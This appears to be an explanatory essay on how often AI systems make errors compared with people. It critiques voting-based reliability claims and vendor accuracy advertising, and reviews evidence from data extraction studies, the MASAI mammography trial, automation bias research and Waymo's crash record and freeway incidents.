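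Chen proves that the pairwise correlations between models' errors, which researchers often report, cannot show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each miss 10 questions out of 100, and each pair has exactly one missed question in common. The pairwise correlations are the same whether all three models miss the same shared question or each pair shares a different one, in which case no question is missed by all three. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together 2.1% of the time, less than half the observed rate.

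Even when one model has the right answer, the system has to identify it. On a hard set of general questions, the best single model got 85% right, while at least one of 15 models was right on 97% of the questions. On an easier set, where there was less to gain, Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question. They captured little or none of the possible improvement, and one chose the best overall model every time.

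Competition mathematics is much harder than reading invoices, so 5.2% is not an estimate for office work. The share of routine cases that every copy gets wrong is probably far smaller, but a claim of one error in a million holds only if that share is below one in a million. Showing this takes about 3 million cases, as many as testing the whole system would. Voting can still be useful without such proof, as double entry is for typists.

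### The Six Sigma Agent

Researchers at Lyzr, a company that sells software for building AI agents, make a much stronger claim about office work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting reduced their system's errors to 3.4 per million actions on financial documents, customer support tickets and contracts. That figure exactly matches Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that Motorola introduced in the 1980s and that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

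Their system splits a job into small actions and gives each action to five model instances, drawn from three companies' cheaper models. A program groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. The largest group wins, and a model picks the best answer in it. If the vote is too close, the system adds more instances, up to 13.

Patel and colleagues calculated the figure of 3.4 per million rather than counting errors. They used the majority-vote calculation given above, with an error rate of 5% per copy, and assumed that the copies' errors were independent. They state in an appendix that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". They do not report how many actions they tested or how many went wrong. A test would need about 880,000 actions without an error to support a limit of 3.4 per million.

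The paper also misapplies the formula, which gives about one error per million for 13 copies and 33 per million for nine, while the paper reports 3.4 and 80. The figure of 3.4 appears to be the Six Sigma target, entered as though it were a result.

The larger problem is independence. Patel and colleagues do allow for shared errors, by supposing that the copies all fail or succeed together a fraction ρ of the time and are independent otherwise:

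system error = (1 − ρ) × error if independent + ρ × error of one copy

They put ρ at about 0.08 when the copies come from different companies' models. With 13 copies, the system's error is then:

0.92 × 0.0001% + 0.08 × 5% ≈ 0.4%

That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the advertised rate. At 1,000 actions an hour, there would be four errors an hour instead of about one every 300 hours.

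Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that 11 copies could meet the standard with a ρ of about 0.99, but this result comes from an algebra error. Their own equation gives an error rate of 4.95% in that case, barely below the 5% of a single copy. Eleven copies would miss the standard even with no shared errors, and 13 copies would meet it only if ρ were no more than about 0.00005.

The voting record also fits poorly with the assumed error rate. Patel and colleagues report that about 11% of actions had contested votes, and give a 3–2 split as an example. If each copy erred independently 5% of the time, at least two of the five would be wrong on only 2.3% of actions. The models may have made more errors than assumed, or the tasks may have had more than one reasonable answer. The count may also include 4–1 splits, since the system added copies after one in a worked example.

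Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors that all the copies share. They saw it fail when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had. The method may still be useful, because a fall from 5% to 0.4% would remove more than nine errors in ten. But the 0.4% figure is a calculation, so an office would have to measure its own error rate before relying on it.

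### Claims made to customers

Customers usually see much less of the evidence than readers of a research paper. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records and drafted clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 per 100,000 for "severe" ones.

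These are the same number, so a buyer would need to know how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one, and what the rate's denominator is. If the rate is one error per 100,000 statements, and a note contains 50 statements, about one note in 2,000 has a serious error. If it is one per 100,000 notes, serious errors are 50 times rarer. Either way, supporting the claim would take about 300,000 error-free cases.

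The Texas attorney general investigated and found the metrics "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces patient data in real time, according to HIPAA Journal. The company settled in September 2024 without a fine, but denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had not misrepresented its hallucination rate. The case did not establish how often the system actually erred.

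*The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes the company's promise that the product would write notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". A doctor who takes this literally may stop reading the notes carefully and miss errors, which would then stay in the record. Another law firm's article on the case, Fox Rothschild's *AI Companies Need to Be Transparent Texas AG Says* (2024), advises companies that advertise a metric to define it and describe how they calculated it.

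In legal research, the dispute was over what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis advertised an AI research tool as providing "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford-led team (Magesh, Surani and colleagues) put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and its competitor Thomson Reuters. They found that each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

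LexisNexis answered that it had promised reliable linked citations, not perfect answers. Its claim and the Stanford result can both be true, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the statement beside it. But a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" on a product page would probably have expected more than working links. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, on the kinds of questions its customers ask, showed about 90% accuracy for its main tool, which still means about one wrong answer in ten. The Stanford questions included some with false premises, so they were probably harder than typical queries. The tools have changed since 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how today's versions perform.

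The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, had better evidence in its case against Workado, a company that sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC's August 2025 complaint, traces the figure to students in Norway, who had developed the model behind the detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online with their test results.

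The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company advertised that the detector also worked on text from other AI models. It never tested either claim. The students had tested non-academic text, and their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, so the error rate was at least 25.5%, or 15 times the 1.7% the advertisement implied.

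The complaint also states that the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written non-academic text, which it describes as barely better than a coin toss. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing as AI-written, and the 74.5% suggests that the detector did considerably better than that. The FTC's case was sound, but its press release confused the share of AI text detected with overall accuracy when it gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content.

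Workado agreed to an order, approved 3–0 by the FTC's commissioners, that bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must also post a description of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. This posting requirement would be useful for any seller, because it lets buyers see whether the test resembles their own work.

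### What a checkable claim must state

A buyer can check a claim about errors only if the seller gives enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test. A claim for an invoice-reading program might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Reading the total due on an invoice |
| Inputs | Typed invoices in English, chosen at random from all those that 40 client companies received |
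| Definition of error | Any total that differs from the invoice by a cent or more, before a person checks it |
| Sample size and errors found | 63,000 totals read, 2 wrong |
| Share of cases declined | 1,300 of 64,300 invoices, or 2%, passed to a person |
| Date | September 2026, with the version of the program |

Two errors in 63,000 totals give 95% confidence that the program gets no more than one in 10,000 wrong. This result applies only to typed English invoices from companies like those 40. A buyer would need a new test for handwritten invoices, or if the supplier had updated the program since this test.

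The definition of error has to state the unit and whether the count comes before or after a clerk's review. The sample size has to be the number of different invoices, not repeated readings of the same ones. The seller should also say who marked the answers and how, since two careless mistakes in marking could double the error count or reduce it to zero.

Sellers have the strongest reason to leave out the share of cases declined, because declining difficult cases can lower a program's error rate. In the example, people have to read the 1,300 declined invoices, which are likely to be the hardest ones. If they get 5% of those wrong, they will add 65 errors to the program's two. The office will then have 67 wrong totals, or about one in 1,000 invoices, which is ten times the limit in the seller's claim.

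## AI systems in use, compared with people

Researchers have rarely compared AI systems and people on the same routine work, marked in the same way. Most who test AI on such work treat people's answers as correct and count how often the system's answers differ, which makes the human error rate zero by definition. Breast screening and driving provide better records, because a missed tumour or a crash usually comes to light whether a person or an AI system was responsible.

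### Extracting data from research papers

People often make mistakes when copying figures out of clinical trials. Zhu and colleagues tested Chinese students, who got 35% of the numbers wrong when working alone and 22% wrong after comparing answers in pairs.

*AI-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner et al., 2025) compared data extraction by versions of Anthropic's Claude, with a person verifying the results, to extraction by people alone. The comparison used six real reviews covering 63 studies and 9,341 items. Measured against the same reference answers, the AI-assisted method got 9.0% of items wrong and people alone got 11.0% wrong. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The most frequent error with both methods was leaving something out. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

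AI tools have done less well when no person checked the results. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested three models on 36 studies, with 504 background facts and 208 outcome figures in each session. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* tested AI-assisted extraction on health economics studies.

| Study | System | Material | Items wrong, incomplete or missing |
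|---|---|---|---|
| *Performance of large language models* | Claude 3 Sonnet | Background facts | 7.6% |
| *Performance of large language models* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Background facts | 9.8% |
| *Performance of large language models* | ChatGPT-4o | Background facts | 18.4% |
| *Performance of large language models* | ChatGPT-4o | Outcomes | 35.6% |
| *Evaluating AI Performance* | AI-assisted extraction | All types | 27.1% |

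Telling the models to reason step by step or review their own answers made little difference. In the health economics test, about half of the failures were wrong values, and the rest were mostly missing or incomplete ones. Wrong values were most common among costs, where they made up a quarter of the extracted figures, but overall accuracy was lowest for study characteristics, at about 63%. The extracted data for every study in that test contained at least one error.

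The models in the table are old. Current ones probably do better, though nobody can infer from these results how much better.

The choice of reference answers may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues compared data extracted by ChatGPT and the research tool Elicit with data extracted by two people. The tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision (the share of extracted items that were right) and recall (the share of right items found). *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* compared extractions by a system built on the open model Llama 3 with those the study's researchers had made for an earlier review.

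Neither design can identify cases in which the program was right and the people were wrong. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, which pairs GPT-5.2 with a Gemini model, acknowledges that errors may remain even after two people have extracted the data and resolved their differences. If the reference is wrong on 10% of items and a program is wrong on 5%, and their errors are independent, the two will disagree on about 14.5% of items, nearly three times the program's true error rate.

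AI systems and people also make different kinds of errors. Helms Andersen and colleagues found that the tools had made up seven values, or 4% of the data. A tired person is more likely to copy a number from the wrong row than to invent one. An invented value can be harder to catch because it often looks plausible and the reviewer can't trace it to another row.

Two models can catch some of each other's errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that a single model is about 80% accurate. It cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were 94% accurate on the answers they agreed on, while the share of invented values fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. This is a useful improvement, but 6% of the agreed answers were still wrong, and someone had to deal with the answers on which the models disagreed.

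### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because its researchers assigned people at random and followed them for two years. It tested whether AI could take over part of the work of reading mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. About 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

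Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are tumours the radiologists missed, and others grew after the examination.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
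| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but did not show that it was better.

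Part of the rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, could reflect unnecessary diagnoses. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 were probably tumours that the next screening would have found, and catching those early may help. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding these also raises the share.

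Screening with AI did not come close to zero error in the trial. About one in five cancers appeared only after a clear result, and about 15 in every 1,000 women had a false alarm. A radiologist looked at every examination, so the results don't show what would happen without one.

### When people check a machine

Most offices that adopt AI have a person check its output. People are often poor at noticing a machine's errors, which limits how much this checking helps.

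Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, then deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40.

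| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small and put no patient at risk, so the effect may be smaller in a clinic. On the other hand, people who get wrong suggestions 30% of the time are often reminded to be careful, while people checking a program that errs once in 10,000 cases almost never are. People also miss a larger share of the signals they are watching for when those signals are rare.

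Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose a program gets 10 fields wrong out of 10,000, and a reviewer catches and fixes 7 of them. If the reviewer also makes one correct field in 1,000 wrong, the review adds about 10 errors, and the file ends up with 13 instead of 10. This reviewer improves the file only if the program's error rate is above about one in 700. As programs improve, an office can reach a point where review adds more errors than it removes, and it won't know unless it measures the reviewer's errors as well as the program's.

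*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people could not tell which of its answers to overrule.

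These averages cover many different ways of dividing the work between people and programs. In MASAI, the program was used mostly to decide where a second radiologist was needed, and the first radiologist still had to form an opinion. Helms Andersen and colleagues propose a similar approach for research data, in which one person and one AI tool each extract the data and a second person compares the results. The first person doesn't see the AI's answers while extracting the data, so their errors should be more independent of the AI's than if they only reviewed its answers. Barchard and Pace found the same advantage for double entry over checking by eye. The drawback of the proposed approach is that it saves one person's work rather than two people's.

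### 271 million miles

Driving probably provides the largest public record of AI doing a routine human job. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes its cars had with an estimate of the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

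In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American insurers' research body, made a separate comparison covering about 50 million of those miles, from 2021 to 2024. They read the reports of hundreds of incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
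|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed, Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death, Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Serious enough to report to police, Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Any injury, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

Based on Waymo's figures, its cars have one injury crash every 60,000 hours of driving, compared with one every 10,600 hours for human drivers, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

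These rates count crashes rather than errors, regardless of who caused them. Teoh and colleagues came closer to an error rate by judging that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 reportable crashes, which is one such crash for every 5 million miles. They did not calculate a matching figure for human drivers.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police-recorded crashes in the areas where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this method for the company's first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

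People don't report about 32% of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Dropping the correction altogether would be unfair to Waymo, though, because the company has to report even minor injuries. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not suit every city.

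The other adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Robotaxis spend more time than average in busy districts, where people crash more often, so Waymo gives those districts more weight in its benchmark. The effect is largest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, and correcting for unreported crashes raises that only to about 1.9. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources agree to within about 2% after the same correction.

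San Francisco also accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, so the 82% reduction depends partly on that city's heavily adjusted benchmark. With the lower figure as the San Francisco benchmark, Waymo's cars still had about 71% fewer injury crashes overall. The lower figure is probably too low, because it includes quieter places where the cars did not operate.

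Other objections concern what the comparison leaves out:

- Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues found. An empty car has fewer people in it to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. The airbag figures are a useful check here, since an airbag can deploy without anyone being hurt.
- The human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober and attentive driver would do better than the benchmark, by an amount that neither comparison measures.
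- Waymo supplies its own mileage. No national rule requires companies to report it, so Teoh and colleagues had to use the company's figures too.
- Waymo's staff can advise its cars remotely, so the record belongs to the cars and their support staff together.

Teoh and colleagues add that their reading of the crash reports was subjective, and that some reports contained little detail. They found that the rate of reportable crashes in San Francisco was only 35% lower than for people, and in Austin it was 3% higher, although the Austin figure came from two crashes.

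Different methods nevertheless give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which does not depend on police reports. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars with modern safety aids. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction is unlikely to be luck, because it has stayed similar as the distance driven has grown.

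The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, Waymo's cars rarely struck the vehicle in front.

### Ten nines of human driving

Waymo's record is relevant to an influential argument that people are far more reliable than AI. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance starts from the US rate of about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion, or ten nines of reliability. Vance's written figure has eleven nines, which is one too many. Vance compares this with about 99.9% for the best models at reading handwritten digits and 99.997% for a carefully trained text generator,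 and concludes that people are around five orders of magnitude more reliable.

The comparison counts a model as failing whenever it gives a wrong answer, but a driver as failing only when somebody dies. ArthurB, a commenter on the post, pointed out that drivers can easily correct many wrong decisions by making another. Suppose a driver makes 100 decisions a mile and a small error on 1% of them, such as drifting toward the next lane or braking late. That is one error a mile, or 25 an hour at 25 miles an hour. If one in 100 million of these errors were fatal, the death rate would be what it is now. Drivers could therefore avoid a death on 99.99999999% of decisions (ten nines) while getting only 99% of them right (two nines).

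Much of the gap between errors and crashes comes from recovery, and not only by the driver. Other drivers brake, lanes are wider than cars, and seat belts and barriers save people when those protections fail. Another commenter suggested crediting road and vehicle engineers with some of the nines of reliability. Airline crews show a similar gap. They made about 7.5 deviations an hour in Dismukes and Berman's observations, but very few flights crash.

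The researcher and writer Gwern replied that 99.9% is close to the maximum score on the digit-reading test, because some of the remaining digits are ambiguous and others are mislabeled. Vance accepted that the test was never designed to measure higher reliability.

A fair version of the argument would count the same event for both drivers, so the assumed 100 decisions a mile would not affect the comparison. At that rate, people have one injury crash per 27 million decisions and Waymo's cars have one per 149 million. Vance wrote in 2022, when driverless cars had covered very little distance, and they have since surpassed people on this measure. Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison, since human drivers would have had only about three in 271 million miles at the national rate.

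Part of the argument still holds despite this criticism. Vance worried that engineers would produce systems that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated, and even a very good average cannot rule that out.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in San Francisco in May. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, they had passed signs saying the ramps were closed. Waymo blamed its software, restricted freeway driving and in June recalled more than 3,800 cars, nearly its whole fleet. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported that the fix was still under development.

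After the cars returned to the freeways, three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 south of San Francisco on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A department spokesman told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May.

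Waymo replied that the construction incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company also stopped its freeway rides in other states. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes this pause as Waymo's second in California that year.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure, because a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone has made an error but doesn't add to the injury rate. Waymo's benchmark also covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how the cars perform on freeways. A regulator who looked only at the average would have missed the problem, but would get a badly distorted view of the cars' overall safety from the work zones alone.

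Nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly, so the error probability is unknown. People drive into work zones too, sometimes because the signs are confusing, but one driver's error is usually a poor guide to what other drivers will do. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a weakness that appeared in Phoenix in April could appear in San Francisco in May, and three cars could make the same error in one closure.

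The same difference between staff and software can arise in an office. Suppose 1,000 clerks process a million forms a day between them, and one day 1,000 of the forms arrive in a new layout. If each clerk has a 10% chance of misreading a new form, they will make about 100 errors on these forms, scattered among many people. Now suppose a single program replaces the clerks and has a 10% chance of misreading every form in a new layout. On average, it will make no errors on nine new layouts out of ten and 1,000 errors on the other one. The long-run average is still 100 errors per layout, but when the program fails, it makes ten times as many errors as the clerks typically would.

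| | 1,000 clerks | One program in 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per new layout | 100 | 100 |
| Errors on most new layouts | about 100 | 0 |
| Errors on a bad one | rarely more than 130 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a second clerk or copy disagrees with a wrong answer | high | almost none |

The figures for clerks are based on the assumption that each clerk errs independently. In practice, a misleading instruction can cause many clerks to err at once, so they would make somewhat more errors on bad days than the table suggests.

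Identical errors are at least easier to trace and correct. Once somebody notices the new layout, the office can find all 1,000 affected forms and run them again. A single repair fixes every copy. A manager who finds one clerk's error, by contrast, learns almost nothing about where the other 99 are. But somebody has to notice the problem, and the repair has to work. Waymo's incidents were conspicuous and the company acted within weeks, yet its cars were driving into closed work zones again less than six months later.
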